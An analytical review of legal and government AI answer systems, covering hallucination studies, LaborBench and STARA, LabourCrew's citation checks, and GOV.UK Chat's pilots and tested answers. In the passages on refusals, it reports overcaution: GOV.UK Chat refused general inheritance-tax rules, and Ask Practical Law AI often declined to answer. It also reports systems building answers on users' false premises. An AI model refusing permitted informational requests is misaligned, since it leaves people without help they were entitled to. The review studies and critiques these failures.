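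The two rates probably come from different tests. The broader claim-level rates match the hallucination figures in the May paper, which used a method from *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). Under that method, a claim is a hallucination only if it appears neither in the reference answer nor in any retrieved chunk. A claim that conflicts with one chunk but agrees with another is therefore left out of the broader count, though a separate search for contradictions could still flag it.

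The same definition makes the broader rate lower than a reader might expect. If a model adds a claim from its training that also appears in the reference answer, Ru and colleagues count it as "self-knowledge", not as a hallucination. Such a claim may well be correct, but it is not faithful to the retrieved chunks. For GPT-5 with E5 on the GDPR, 8.6% of claims were self-knowledge and another 5.6% were hallucinated, so a reader who compared the answers with the retrieved chunks would have found no support for about one claim in seven.

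A more serious problem with the strict rates is that RefChecker is poor at recognising contradictions. In May, Das and colleagues compared its labels with the legal expert's on 838 claims. The expert found seven contradictions among the GDPR claims. RefChecker caught one, and its precision of 2.6% implies that it also raised about 37 false alarms. On the civil code, it caught eight of 24 and raised about 25 false alarms. The strict rates are therefore weak evidence for the August study's conclusion that GPT-5 contradicts the law less often than GPT-4, although that conclusion may be true.

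The expert's labels give a better comparison of the two kinds of error. The expert labelled 579 of the 838 claims as supported by the text, 228 as unsupported and 31 as contradicted, so unsupported claims outnumbered contradicted ones by about seven to one. These claims came from GPT-4's reference answers, which the expert had already accepted as correct. The reference answers therefore contain errors, and a system that repeats one gets credit for it.

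Other automatic graders have similar faults. In a test on Korean statutes, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that GPT-4o agreed with human graders 88.3% of the time and tended to mark down answers that were more specific than the official one. In *RT4CHART*, Yu (2026) relabelled a general RAG benchmark and found 1.68 times as many hallucinations as the original labels showed. So the true rates in the Luxembourg study could be higher or lower than the published ones. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), even human annotators disagreed, mainly over whether a legal text supported a statement or left it open. The models' most common mistake was to treat an open statement as supported.

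Neither rate counts omissions. One benchmark question asks for the minimum age at which a child can validly consent to the processing of personal data. Article 8 of the GDPR sets the age at 16 for online services but lets member states lower it to 13. The answer "16" would pass a claim-by-claim check but still mislead a parent in a country with a lower limit.

The May paper reports how many of the reference answer's claims each system reproduced. On the GDPR, GPT-5 with BM25 reproduced 78% and GPT-4 with E5 reproduced 63%. Not every missing claim would change a reader's conclusion, but GPT-4's hallucination rate is low partly because its answers are shorter, and shorter answers are more likely to omit an exception that would change it.

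### The "citizen" questions

Das and colleagues also sort the questions by who might ask them: a legal expert, a civil officer with some legal knowledge, or a citizen. The citizen questions had the lowest answer-level hallucination rate of the three groups in 12 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that involve GPT-4 or GPT-5. GPT-5 with BM25 made no hallucinated claims in its answers to the 20 citizen questions on the GDPR, whereas 23.1% of its answers to the expert questions had at least one. These results mostly contradict Das and colleagues' conclusion that questions from non-experts are particularly challenging.

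The conclusion rests largely on two results for the civil code. With the BM25 search method, Llama's rate was 80% on the citizen questions and 26.2% on the expert questions, while Mixtral's was 71.4% and 20.4%. GPT-5's rate was 2.9% with the same method, so the weaker models probably explain the high rates more than the search does.

GPT-4, not citizens, wrote all the questions, and the legal expert then judged from each question's complexity which kind of person it suited. The questions are tidy and factual, such as the one about a child's age of consent, and they use the law's own terms. GPT-5 handles them well, but that is little evidence of how it would handle the vague or mistaken questions that people often ask.

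### Commercial tools for lawyers in 2024

The best-known error rates for legal RAG tools are older and come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which tested three commercial products for American lawyers between March and May 2024. The products' makers had advertised RAG as a way to avoid hallucinations. The researchers published their 202 queries in advance, so they could not later pick the ones that failed, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one query in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three.

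These rates are not comparable with the Luxembourg ones because Magesh's graders checked whether an answer was true of American law, while the Luxembourg software compared it with the retrieved chunks and a reference answer. An answer that repeats an overruled decision could pass the Luxembourg test but would fail the American one. The American queries were also deliberately difficult, and the researchers do not present their figures as an estimate of errors in everyday use.

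Here too, longer answers gave more opportunities for error. Westlaw's averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Abstention mattered even more. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates, but Lexis+ AI gave an accurate, properly sourced answer to 65% of the queries and Ask Practical Law AI to only 19%. For most of the remaining queries, Ask Practical Law AI declined to answer, gave irrelevant information or cited nothing.

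Better search would not have prevented all the errors. Magesh and colleagues found faulty reasoning in 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, often when the retrieved texts looked relevant. For Lexis+ AI, poor retrieval was the most common cause, contributing to 47% of hallucinated answers. Some mistakes were about a rule's scope. One answer from Ask Practical Law AI was that a dying person's statement could in theory be evidence in any type of case that met the conditions, but the federal rule allows it only in homicide prosecutions and civil cases.

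Westlaw also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled decision without citing the decision. The researchers suspect that the software removed the citation because Westlaw's database had flagged the case, but left the claim in place. If so, a safeguard against bad sources removed the citations readers needed to check the claims most likely to be false.

People still cite the range of 17% to 33% as if it described current tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) repeats it and says the problem is not fading with newer models. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The count has grown, but it does not measure how often a tool errs, because the growth could come from wider use of AI and closer checking by courts as well as from unreliable tools.

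### Questions that assume something false

One of the benchmark's questions is how the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR contains no such requirement. Das and colleagues report that many of the systems nevertheless based their answers on this false premise. A small business that received such an answer might spend days looking for a registry that doesn't exist.

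The benchmark has only 13 false-premise questions, eight on the GDPR and five on the civil code, so Mixtral's rate of 100% on the civil code with BM25 means five flawed answers. GPT-5 with BM25 gave no flawed answers to the 13 questions, which the researchers describe as resilience. But the expert's set has 26 such questions on the GDPR and, judging by the percentages, 31 on the civil code. In that set, 31% of the same system's answers on the GDPR and 32% on the civil code contained a hallucinated claim. Its perfect score on the benchmark was probably due to luck or easier questions.

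Among the expert's questions, those with false premises produced a higher rate than general research questions in ten of 12 comparisons. The gap varied greatly. For GPT-5 on the civil code, the rates were 38.7% and 15.4% with E5, but 32.3% and 30.8% with BM25.

The software counts unsupported claims, so these figures are not the share of answers that accepted the premise. An answer that correctly rejects the premise can still contain an unsupported claim. For example, "The GDPR requires no public registry" is true, but the software could mark it as unsupported if no single chunk says so and the reference answer lacks it too. Someone would have to read the answers to find out how often the systems were misled.

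Magesh and colleagues did read the answers in their study, and found that accuracy was highest on the 22 false-premise queries. Agreement with a mistaken user contributed to at most 6% of any commercial tool's hallucinated answers. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. One query asked for a case establishing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach solar panels. A model can reject that premise more easily than one about a public registry, which a data protection law might plausibly require. Ask Practical Law AI also avoided most errors on the false-premise queries by refusing to answer.

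It did fail when asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the US Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, when in fact she had joined the majority.

False premises also occur in questions about the news, but they may be especially common in legal questions from people without a lawyer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that such people often rely on popular misconceptions about the law, and that the most likely bad outcome is an answer based on the misconception. This argument is plausible, but the paper does not support it with measurements.

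### Newer models

Several studies from 2026 test newer models on legal texts, but none repeats the Luxembourg method. The closest is the German test of recent amendments, in which ChatGPT-5.1 did well once it had the right version of the statute.

Zhou and colleagues reported the highest error rates. In their September study of AI agents on Chinese law, they found at least one error in 89% to 92% of runs with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates differ from the Luxembourg rates mostly because the methods differed. Zhou's graders looked for 27 types of error and examined the agent's intermediate steps as well as its final answer, which, as with long answers, raised the chance of finding at least one error. The multiple-choice and other closed questions were also deliberately hard.

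Choosing between similar rules remains difficult. In *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.2 had to identify which of several easily confused statutes applied to a case. When at least one applied, it selected exactly the right ones 58.6% of the time. Adding a step that checked each candidate statute in reverse raised this to 88.7%. Showing the model worked examples instead made it miss fewer statutes but choose more wrong ones.

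On short texts, the strongest models seem to do much better. *Confidently Wrong* (July 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7 with the researchers' own rule-based program on 949 legal questions, most of them about clauses in contracts and privacy policies. Only the program was right on 34 questions and only Opus on 13, so the program's accuracy was about two percentage points higher. GPT-5.4 did far worse, but the researchers caution against treating that result as the best the model can do. Questions about a single clause are easier than most questions about a statute, because the model does not have to find a definition or an exception elsewhere in the law.

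## Labour statutes: tools that keep track of a law's structure

The software in the Luxembourg study split both laws into passages by length alone. A developer can instead follow the law's own divisions and give the model each passage along with any text it depends on. RTR's staff record cross-references by hand for this purpose, but Jalocha and Michelsen note that software can detect legal cross-references automatically because they are explicit.

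In the test on the German Civil Code, Prior and colleagues found the highest recall when the chunks followed the code's sections and subsections. More elaborate methods that overrode these divisions did worse. Using cross-references helps with fewer questions. *StrucChunk* reports that on one benchmark, for questions that depend on a cross-reference, a method that used cross-references did 2.3% better than one that used only the law's hierarchy, but it did 1.8% worse on the other questions. Cross-references added almost nothing when the question already named the article. Lay readers seldom know which article they need, so they may benefit from cross-references more than lawyers do.

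These results concern only the search. Two projects on labour law also tested the answers.

### Restoring the context of a fragment

STARA, the Statutory Research Assistant, is a tool developed at Stanford University to find every provision in a legal code that meets a given description. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a paragraph in the United States Code about cost savings from transferring agencies "to the Corporation". The paragraph is an item in a list, not a full sentence. A general RAG system retrieved the neighbouring paragraphs, which did not explain the purpose of the list or which corporation it meant. STARA added the headings above the paragraph, the definition of "Corporation" and the start of the sentence, which required the President to send Congress a reorganisation plan within 120 days.

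The software splits the code into its smallest numbered units and records where each one belongs. It then combines or divides them into chunks of about 1,000 words. To each chunk it can add the headings, the definitions that apply, the opening words of a sentence that continues as a list, and any later text that changes the chunk's meaning. A keyword filter removes clearly irrelevant provisions, and a language model (Llama 3.3 70B in the 2025 tests) checks every remaining one.

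Surani and colleagues measured the effect of the additions on a different task, listing federal crimes. For samples of 50 provisions, they checked whether the model had correctly extracted the offence, its severity and the penalty. With improved instructions but no added context, it succeeded in 32% of cases. Adding the sentence openings and later modifications, to put divided sentences back together, raised this to 70%. Adding headings, definitions and cross-references as well raised it to 76%, but this last gain is three provisions out of 50 and could be chance.

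### LaborBench and its scores

Each American state has its own unemployment insurance law within a federal framework. The US Department of Labor publishes tables comparing these laws, which take a team of lawyers about six months to prepare. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) turned the 2023 edition of the tables into LaborBench, a benchmark of about 3,700 questions. One question, asked about each state, is whether claimants can choose to have state income tax withheld from their benefits.

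The tests described here used only yes-or-no questions. Hariri and Ho created many of them from tables that list only the states with a particular provision. If a state was missing from the table, they recorded "no" as the reference answer.

They tested ordinary RAG with five models from 2024, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In March 2026, Afane, Hariri and colleagues reported in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* how STARA and two commercial tools, Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys and the survey function of Lexis+ AI, performed on 1,647 questions. In the table, precision is the percentage of a tool's "yes" answers that match the reference answers, and recall is the percentage of the reference "yes" answers that the tool also gave.

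| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, average | 66 | 57 | 81 |
| Ordinary RAG, most accurate combination | 72 | 67 | 67 |
| Westlaw AI | 58 | 50 | 91 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64 | 69 | 29 |
| STARA | 83 | 76 | 87 |
| STARA, after corrections to the reference answers | 92 | 94 | 89 |

The 66% that Afane and colleagues describe as the best RAG result is the average across Hariri and Ho's combinations of search method and model. The most accurate combination, which used Google's software for both, reached 72%, so STARA's lead over ordinary RAG was about 11 percentage points before any corrections. Keeping track of the law's structure probably explains some of this lead, but STARA also checked every provision that passed its filter, whereas the RAG systems gave the model at most five sections. STARA took days to complete the benchmark.

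Westlaw's accuracy was about 58%, the same as a tool would get by answering "no" to every question. Its precision was 50%, so it gave as many wrong "yes" answers as right ones. Its total number of errors therefore equals the number of questions whose reference answer is "yes", which must be about 42% of the total. A tool that always answered "no" would get only those questions wrong.

Westlaw's tool was at a disadvantage because it accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanations from the questions. Lexis+ AI accepts 5,000 characters, but its answers depended on how many states the researchers asked about at once. When they asked about three states instead of all states, 12 of 24 answers changed, and accuracy on those 24 rose from 66% to 83%. Someone who asks only about their own state may therefore get more accurate answers than the table shows.

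### Two kinds of base period

To receive unemployment benefits, a worker must have earned enough during a "base period", which is usually the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. For a claim made in May 2026, the base period is calendar year 2025. A person who started their first job in October 2025 would have only three months of wages that count.

Many states therefore offer an *alternative* base period, usually the last four completed quarters, to anyone who did not earn enough in the regular one. The alternative period would add the wages from January to March 2026. Some states also have an *extended* base period, which reaches further back for people who could not work because of an injury or illness. The extended period would not help the new worker, who had no earlier wages.

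One LaborBench question is whether a state has an alternative base period. For Indiana, Westlaw's tool answered "True" and cited a real provision. Its explanation correctly described the provision as a rule for people who had received workers' compensation (payments made after an injury at work). That condition shows that the rule is an extended base period, so the answer should have been "False". The tool made the same mistake about Kentucky, where the statute uses the term "extended base period".

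The tool had found the provision and described its condition, so better retrieval would not have prevented this error. The two concepts are easy to confuse because both change which wages count and help people who would otherwise not qualify. A new worker in Indiana who relied on the answer might expect benefits and not receive them. Lexis+ AI confused the same concepts for Texas. STARA found 35 of the 38 states on the official list and correctly added Missouri, but it wrongly added Wyoming.

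Utah law has a provision that is similarly easy to misread, which Afane and colleagues use to show the need for careful reading. If the agency overpays a claimant through its own mistake, it cannot recover its legal fees from the claimant, but it can still demand the overpayment. An assistant that described this as a waiver of the debt could lead someone to spend money that they have to repay.

STARA's mistakes were often about when a rule applies. Michigan's code still contains a method of calculating benefits for years that began before October 2000, and STARA reported that Michigan uses it. The benchmark question did not specify whether expired rules count, but a person claiming benefits today needs the current rule.

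STARA also missed provisions because its keyword filter sometimes removed rules with unusual wording before the model could check them. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rules that let people qualify while seeking only part-time work are in regulations or official policy. STARA searched only statutes, so a "no" for those states can match the statute but still be wrong about who qualifies.

### Mistakes in the official answers

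STARA answered "yes" 181 times when the reference answer was "no". Afane and colleagues checked these answers against the statutes and concluded that STARA was right in 135 cases, had misread the law in 44, and had cited the wrong state in two.

Most of the Department's omissions concerned people who were overpaid. For California, its tables gave financial hardship as the only ground for waiving repayment. The statute also allows a waiver when the claimant was not at fault and repayment would be unfair, or when the employer induced the overpayment. For Michigan, nine of the 31 reference answers wrongly indicated that a provision did not exist.

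Counting the 135 answers as correct adds 8.2 percentage points, which raises STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92% after rounding. Because the original answers counted them as wrong, a perfect system could have scored no more than about 92%, and a tool that reproduced the Department's omissions would have scored higher than one that read the statutes correctly.

Any accuracy figure based on a human answer key has this problem, because it measures agreement with the people who wrote the key. This hardly matters when a tool is wrong a third of the time, but when its error rate is close to the key's, small differences between tools mean little unless someone has checked the answers on which the tools and the key disagree. Keys written by a model, such as the Luxembourg study's, need the same check.

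The corrected score of 92% may be slightly too high. The researchers rechecked only cases where STARA and the Department disagreed, so the review could only raise the score. If both had missed a provision, the shared mistake still counts as a correct answer. Some corrections were also matters of judgement, such as counting a Minnesota programme as self-employment assistance because it works in much the same way. The paper discloses that some of its authors helped to develop STARA, and two of them had created LaborBench. A review by outside lawyers who did not know which answers came from STARA would be more convincing.

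It is also fairer to compare the commercial tools' scores of 58% and 64% with STARA's 83% than with its 92%, because the researchers did not recheck all of the commercial tools' answers. Even so, all three figures are based on reference answers that contain errors. For three questions, the researchers did recheck every tool's apparent false "yes" answers, and found that STARA was right in seven of nine, Lexis+ AI in three of eight and Westlaw in five of 47. Correcting all the reference answers could even lower Lexis+ AI's score, because it answered "no" so often that some answers now counted as correct would become errors.

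### LabourCrew's checks on evidence

*LabourCrew* describes a system that answers questions in Bangla about the Bangladesh Labour Act, 2006. The system runs on GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. Its developers wrote the 500 test questions, which two other people checked, and ran the tests themselves.

The system's index, StatuteGraph, divides the Act into chapters, sections, subsections and provisos (clauses that add a condition or exception to a rule). It links units to the larger units that contain them, rules to their provisos, and provisions to the other provisions they cite. After an ordinary search, the software follows these links for up to three steps, so it can find a proviso that shares few words with the question. The system does not yet link provisions in different chapters.

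On the 500 questions, the share of retrieved chunks that were relevant (retrieval precision) rose from 0.52 with search by meaning alone to 0.78 with the full system. Only part of this gain came from using the law's structure. Adding an ordinary keyword search to search by meaning raised precision to 0.69, and adding the links instead raised it to 0.74. The full system uses the links and also plans its searches better.

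Precision also doesn't show whether the search missed an exception. GPT-4.1 judged that the full system's retrieved text covered 91.3% of the content of the reference answers, compared with 89.8% to 90.5% for three other RAG designs. Without the step that follows links, coverage fell to 84.4%. Following links clearly helps this system find relevant text, but the system's advantage over the other designs is small.

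As a further safeguard, LabourCrew keeps a shared record of the evidence it retrieves. One instance of the model argues for the worker and another for the employer. Neither can search, and both may cite only chunks in the record. A separate program then checks that each cited chunk exists and that each quotation matches it word for word. LabourCrew's software removes citations that fail these checks, whereas PolicyBot and RTR's chatbot rely on instructions to keep the model to its sources. The model can still misinterpret a chunk that it quotes accurately.

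This restriction reduced unsupported claims from 6.4% to 1.2% on the same 500 questions, with the rest of the system unchanged. When the two advocates could search for themselves, they cited text outside the shared record, which the system could not verify. The developers believe this, rather than invention, explains most of the additional unsupported claims. Part of the improvement therefore comes from how the system defines support, and some of the 6.4% may have been true statements of the law. The low final rate also depends on the checks before release, since 8.9% of claims were unsupported when the developers switched those off.

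### The threshold for releasing an answer

Before releasing an answer, the software gives each claim a trust score between 0 and 1:

trust = 0.35*v* + 0.25*q* + 0.20*r* + 0.20*c*

Here *v* is the share of cited chunks that are in the record, *q* is the share of quotations that match their chunk exactly, *r* rates how the search found the chunks, and *c* is the model's stated confidence. None of the four directly measures whether the quoted words support the claim, so an advocate could quote a rule exactly, ignore its exception and still score well.

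The developers therefore set the minimum score using claims that a legal reviewer had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Their method, *conformal risk control*, chooses the lowest threshold *t* that satisfies

(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × *R*(*t*) + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.10

where *n* is the number of labelled examples and *R*(*t*) is the rate at which that threshold would wrongly accept unfaithful claims. With 100 examples, *R*(*t*) could be at most 9.1%. The small margin allows for the limited number of examples. If future claims resemble the labelled ones, the expected rate of false acceptance will stay at or below 10%.

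In the test, the rate was 8.1%, better than the 14.7% reached when a language model decided for itself which claims to accept. However, the labelled claims came from the same set of 500 questions, so the result doesn't show that the limit would hold for questions from the public.

The developers also wrote every question from the text of the Act, so LabourCrew had little reason to abstain, and it gave a definite answer to 99% of the questions. The test therefore doesn't show whether the threshold would stop a bad answer to a question that the Act doesn't settle or that rests on a false premise.

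The release rule could create omissions. The system releases an answer if at least one claim passes, and it rejected about one claim in eight. If the rejected claim contained the employer's exception, the worker might receive an answer that is fully supported but misleading. In a human evaluation of a sample of answers, completeness received the lowest of six ratings, though still 4.52 out of 5. Only two people evaluated the answers, and both had legal or research training.

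Neither project tested whether lay readers understood the answers or could use them. LaborBench's questions often came with definitions of the legal terms, which few people who have just lost their job could provide. LabourCrew's developers warn that a non-expert might mistake a released answer for an official decision, and they call the system a research prototype. Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes STARA as a closed beta for policymakers and researchers, who are better able than lay readers to check the provisions it cites.

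## GOV.UK Chat: answers drawn from British government web pages

Unlike STARA and LabourCrew, GOV.UK Chat is open to the public. It is a chatbot in the British government's mobile app that answers questions about tax, benefits, driving and most other subjects covered on GOV.UK, the government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the site, made it available to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users that week, so only about one in seventy had tried the chatbot.

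GOV.UK Chat draws its answers from guidance, not law. GOV.UK pages are written for lay readers and are much easier to follow than a statute, but they already simplify the law, and the chatbot simplifies them again. For tax, it uses general guidance from HMRC, the tax authority, but not HMRC's detailed manuals. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, warns in *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026) that the chatbot may therefore be unsuitable for more complex questions.

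### From 700,000 pages to one answer

GDS explains the design in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), and DSIT, the department responsible for GDS, gives figures in a technical record published in October 2025. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. The software removes types of document that are likely to contain personal data or are unsuitable for a chatbot, which left about 100,000 pages at the time of the record. Launch announcements give the number as 80,000. Whenever an editor publishes or updates a page, the site sends the new text to the chatbot's search index, so the chatbot should rarely use an old copy. The page itself may still be out of date if nobody has updated it.

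The software splits each page at its headings and keeps the headings with each chunk. A sentence such as "You must apply within 14 days" might apply only in Northern Ireland, and a heading two levels up might be the only sign of this. STARA adds headings to fragments of the US Code for the same reason. The record lists about 700,000 chunks.

The software searches them by comparing embeddings, as RTR's does, and then re-ranks the results. GDS staff reviewed every document type on the site and gave each a weight, so that current guidance can rank above an older page with similar wording.

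Before any search, a language model sorts the user's message and chooses a type of response. The chatbot returns greetings and responds to requests for advice by explaining what it can offer instead. If a question is ambiguous, it can ask a clarifying question. GDS added this feature after its first public pilot, in which some users got no answer because of how they had phrased their question.

When GOV.UK can answer a question, the model receives the best chunks of guidance with their headings and a description of each page. It is instructed to use only this guidance and to cite it. If the guidance answers only part of the question, the model writes a *partial answer* and directs the user to the most relevant pages.

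Before the model writes an answer, the software also blocks inappropriate questions and rejects messages that contain an email address, phone number or card number. A language model then checks the written answer for advice, tone and quality, and the user sees only answers that pass. Partly for this reason, the whole answer appears at once, after 10.7 seconds on average. The two documents don't describe a check of each claim or quotation against the retrieved chunks, which LabourCrew performs before it releases an answer.

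The October 2025 record lists the model as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Outside testers may have tested a newer model in May, because GDS designed the system so that the model can be replaced, and its 2026 posts refer only to "Claude models".

### What the 90% measures

GDS ran two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a test version of the app over four weeks. GDS reported in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that accuracy had risen from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% because of its own improvements and better models.

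Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers, but GDS doesn't say how many each graded. Its reviewers scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the website pilot and reviewed answers to 1,338 questions from the app pilot.

Graders counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of content published on GOV.UK. Many of the answers that failed covered only some aspects of the question. GDS therefore counts at least some omissions as errors, whereas the hallucination rates in the Luxembourg study exclude them, so the 10% failure rate looks worse beside those rates than it is. However, the graders compared answers with GOV.UK, so an answer that repeated a gap in the guidance could still pass.

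GDS also reports that the chatbot answered 88% of *in-scope* questions, meaning those that government guidance should cover. If the 90% applies only to questions that received an answer, 100 in-scope questions would produce:

- 88 × 0.90 ≈ 79 accurate answers
- 88 × 0.10 ≈ 9 inaccurate answers
- 12 questions without an answer

GDS's posts and DSIT's record don't confirm or rule out this reading. If the 90% covers all 100 questions, only ten can count as failures, so the graders must have accepted at least two of the 12 non-answers as accurate. They may have done so, because declining is sometimes the right response. The number of accurate answers would then be between 78 and 88. I think the first reading is more likely, because GDS writes about rating "an answer" as accurate.

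GDS has also published no separate accuracy figures for tax, driving and transport, or benefits, the subjects for which demand has been strongest. A mistake about which form to use lowers the average accuracy as much as one that costs someone thousands of pounds.

User satisfaction is even weaker evidence. In a survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. GDS analysed 45 survey responses in the app study, so these percentages probably represent 33 and 29 people. Most users also had no way of knowing whether their answers were right.

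GDS says the chatbot scores higher than popular consumer assistants on questions about government, but doesn't give those assistants' scores. In its May launch post, GDS reported the same level of performance as in the app pilot. In August, GDS described the app's design in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) but gave no new accuracy figure.

### A house, a pension and a childcare scheme

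The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, tested the chatbot with common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG describes three of the answers in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026).

One answer was good. LITRG asked whether someone who had received £5,000 in bank interest needed to complete a tax return. The chatbot correctly explained that savings income requires registration only above £10,000, and added that a return might be necessary in other circumstances. It also described how HMRC collects tax from people who don't complete a return.

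In another answer, the chatbot wrongly told LITRG that no capital gains tax would arise if someone gave a house to their sister. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. If the owner bought the house for £150,000 and it is worth £250,000 on the day of the gift, the gain is £100,000, although the owner has received nothing. Relief usually removes the tax if the house was always the owner's main home, but if it was a second home or one they rented out, they could face a five-figure tax bill.

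LITRG doesn't explain what caused the error. Gifts to a husband, wife or civil partner are usually free of this tax, so the model may have wrongly extended that rule to a sister. If so, better retrieval alone might not have prevented the error.

For the third question, LITRG posed as a pensioner who wrote "My pension is £33,000" and asked whether to pay back a "heating payment". The chatbot answered, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." HMRC recovers this payment from people whose total taxable income is above £35,000, so the answer is right if the pension is the person's only income but wrong if they also have £3,000 in taxable rent.

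The chatbot's answer starts with a definite "no" that the facts in the question don't justify. It then suggests checking whether the user's income is over the threshold and links to the right guidance, but LITRG is concerned that a user may read only the first line. An automated check of each claim might not solve this, because the later sentences contain the missing condition.

*The model is not the service* (2026), a paper by Bearing & Course Advisory, recounts a childcare question from a report in The Times, in which the tax expert Dan Neidle criticised the chatbot's answers. The user asked how a £1,000 rise in their £99,000 income would affect their eligibility for Tax-Free Childcare, a government contribution to childcare costs. The chatbot reportedly replied that they would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit affecting them at that level.

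The conclusion may be right, because a parent loses eligibility only if their expected *adjusted net income* (taxable income after certain deductions) is over £100,000. A £1,000 rise from £99,000 brings the parent to exactly £100,000, which is still within the limit.

The problem is the stated reason, which most parents would take to mean that they need not worry about a limit, when any further income could end their eligibility. A more generous reading is that the limit did not yet apply. If the £99,000 was only a salary, a little savings interest could already put a parent over the limit. Someone with a higher salary might still qualify after deducting pension contributions.

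DSIT rejected the criticism, saying that the chatbot had responded appropriately to Neidle's questions, according to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*. On the childcare question, the chatbot's conclusion is easier to defend than the reason it gave. Horton (2026) notes in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* that Neidle also objected to an answer about capital gains tax.

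Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". GDS's reports on the pilots do not compare the chatbot with helpline staff. Bearing & Course Advisory points out that helpline staff can ask for more information, recognise an exception or pass the caller to a specialist, so comparing single answers leaves out much of what they do.

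All these tests were small and unsystematic. LITRG doesn't say how many questions it asked, and critics tend to publish the worst answers. If the chatbot were accurate 90% of the time, someone who asked it 20 separate questions would still have about an 88% chance of getting at least one bad answer (1 − 0.9²⁰), so the published errors are compatible with GDS's figure. LITRG says its own results suggested lower accuracy for tax, but acknowledges that its sample was much smaller. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (July 2026) describes the same LITRG tests and adds no new ones.

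### Refusals and missing details

The consumer organisation Which? also tested the chatbot with questions that Which? readers often ask. When a Which? writer asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, the chatbot replied that it could not give advice or could not answer. On the third attempt, the writer got a message saying that the response did not meet the chatbot's content guidelines and might be unclear or misleading. The writer rephrased the question, as the message suggested, but still got no answer.

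The check for advice probably caused this refusal. Declining to recommend a plan for someone's estate is reasonable, but the rules on tax-free gifts are general information. GOV.UK Chat could have explained those rules and declined only to recommend what the person should do. GDS may not count a refusal like this in its accuracy figure, but the user still has to start again with a search engine or another chatbot.

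The chatbot gave a better answer to a question about the taxes a new landlord pays. It said that rent is subject to income tax and that the first £1,000 is tax-free, and it gave the reporting limits and the registration deadline. But it didn't mention that a landlord must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting actual expenses. A landlord with £9,000 in rent and £3,000 in allowable expenses has a taxable profit of £8,000 using the allowance, or £6,000 deducting expenses. A landlord who read only the chatbot's answer might deduct both and declare £5,000. The answer also didn't mention that mortgage interest is not an ordinary deductible expense.

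Which? also criticises the omission of the Making Tax Digital rules, which since April 2026 have required some landlords and self-employed people to keep digital records and report to HMRC more often. This seems less serious, because the rules currently apply to people who had more than £50,000 of the relevant income in the 2024–25 tax year, and few new landlords will have had that much unless they were also self-employed.

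When the writer asked about Making Tax Digital directly, the chatbot gave a detailed answer with the thresholds and dates. The guidance was therefore in its source text, but the chatbot had left it out of its answer to the broader question. A lay reader who had never heard of the rule wouldn't have known to ask about it.

### When the chatbot should ask a question first

The chatbot could have given a definite answer to the winter fuel question if it had first asked, "Do you have any taxable income besides your pension?" However, GDS introduced clarifying questions for ambiguous queries, and "My pension is £33,000" is clear. It leaves out a fact that the user doesn't know is relevant. To detect the omission, the model has to compare the conditions in the guidance with the facts in the question.

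GDS hasn't published a test of clarifying questions on their own. The 88% answer rate dates from after GDS introduced them, but there is no earlier rate to compare it with. Even a higher answer rate would not show that the answers had improved.

Asking more questions also has drawbacks. Users wait about ten seconds for each response, and GDS found that they wanted faster answers. Some questions are also hard for a lay reader to answer. For example, few people know their adjusted net income, so the chatbot would have to explain the term before asking for the amount. After several questions about their circumstances, users could reasonably assume that the chatbot had checked everything relevant, even if it had missed a condition.

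For simple thresholds, I think a conditional answer is better: "You can keep the payment if your total taxable income, including your pension, is £35,000 or less." This is barely longer than the answer LITRG received, requires no personal information and makes the condition hard to miss. Clarifying questions are more useful when the possible answers won't fit into a sentence or two, for instance when the rules depend on where in the UK the person lives and whether they are employed.

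Only an adviser with access to the user's records can answer some questions. Some pilot users wanted to speak to one, and GDS is working on a way to transfer users to departmental support staff.

### General chatbots on questions about government

Many people will put the same questions to a general chatbot. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), the Open Data Institute, a research organisation in London, tested how well such models answer questions about GOV.UK content. The researchers collected 2,781 pages from the site and used a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to write 22,066 questions with reference answers. To make the questions sound natural, they based the style on online forum posts, and they varied the imagined person's age, education, income and region.

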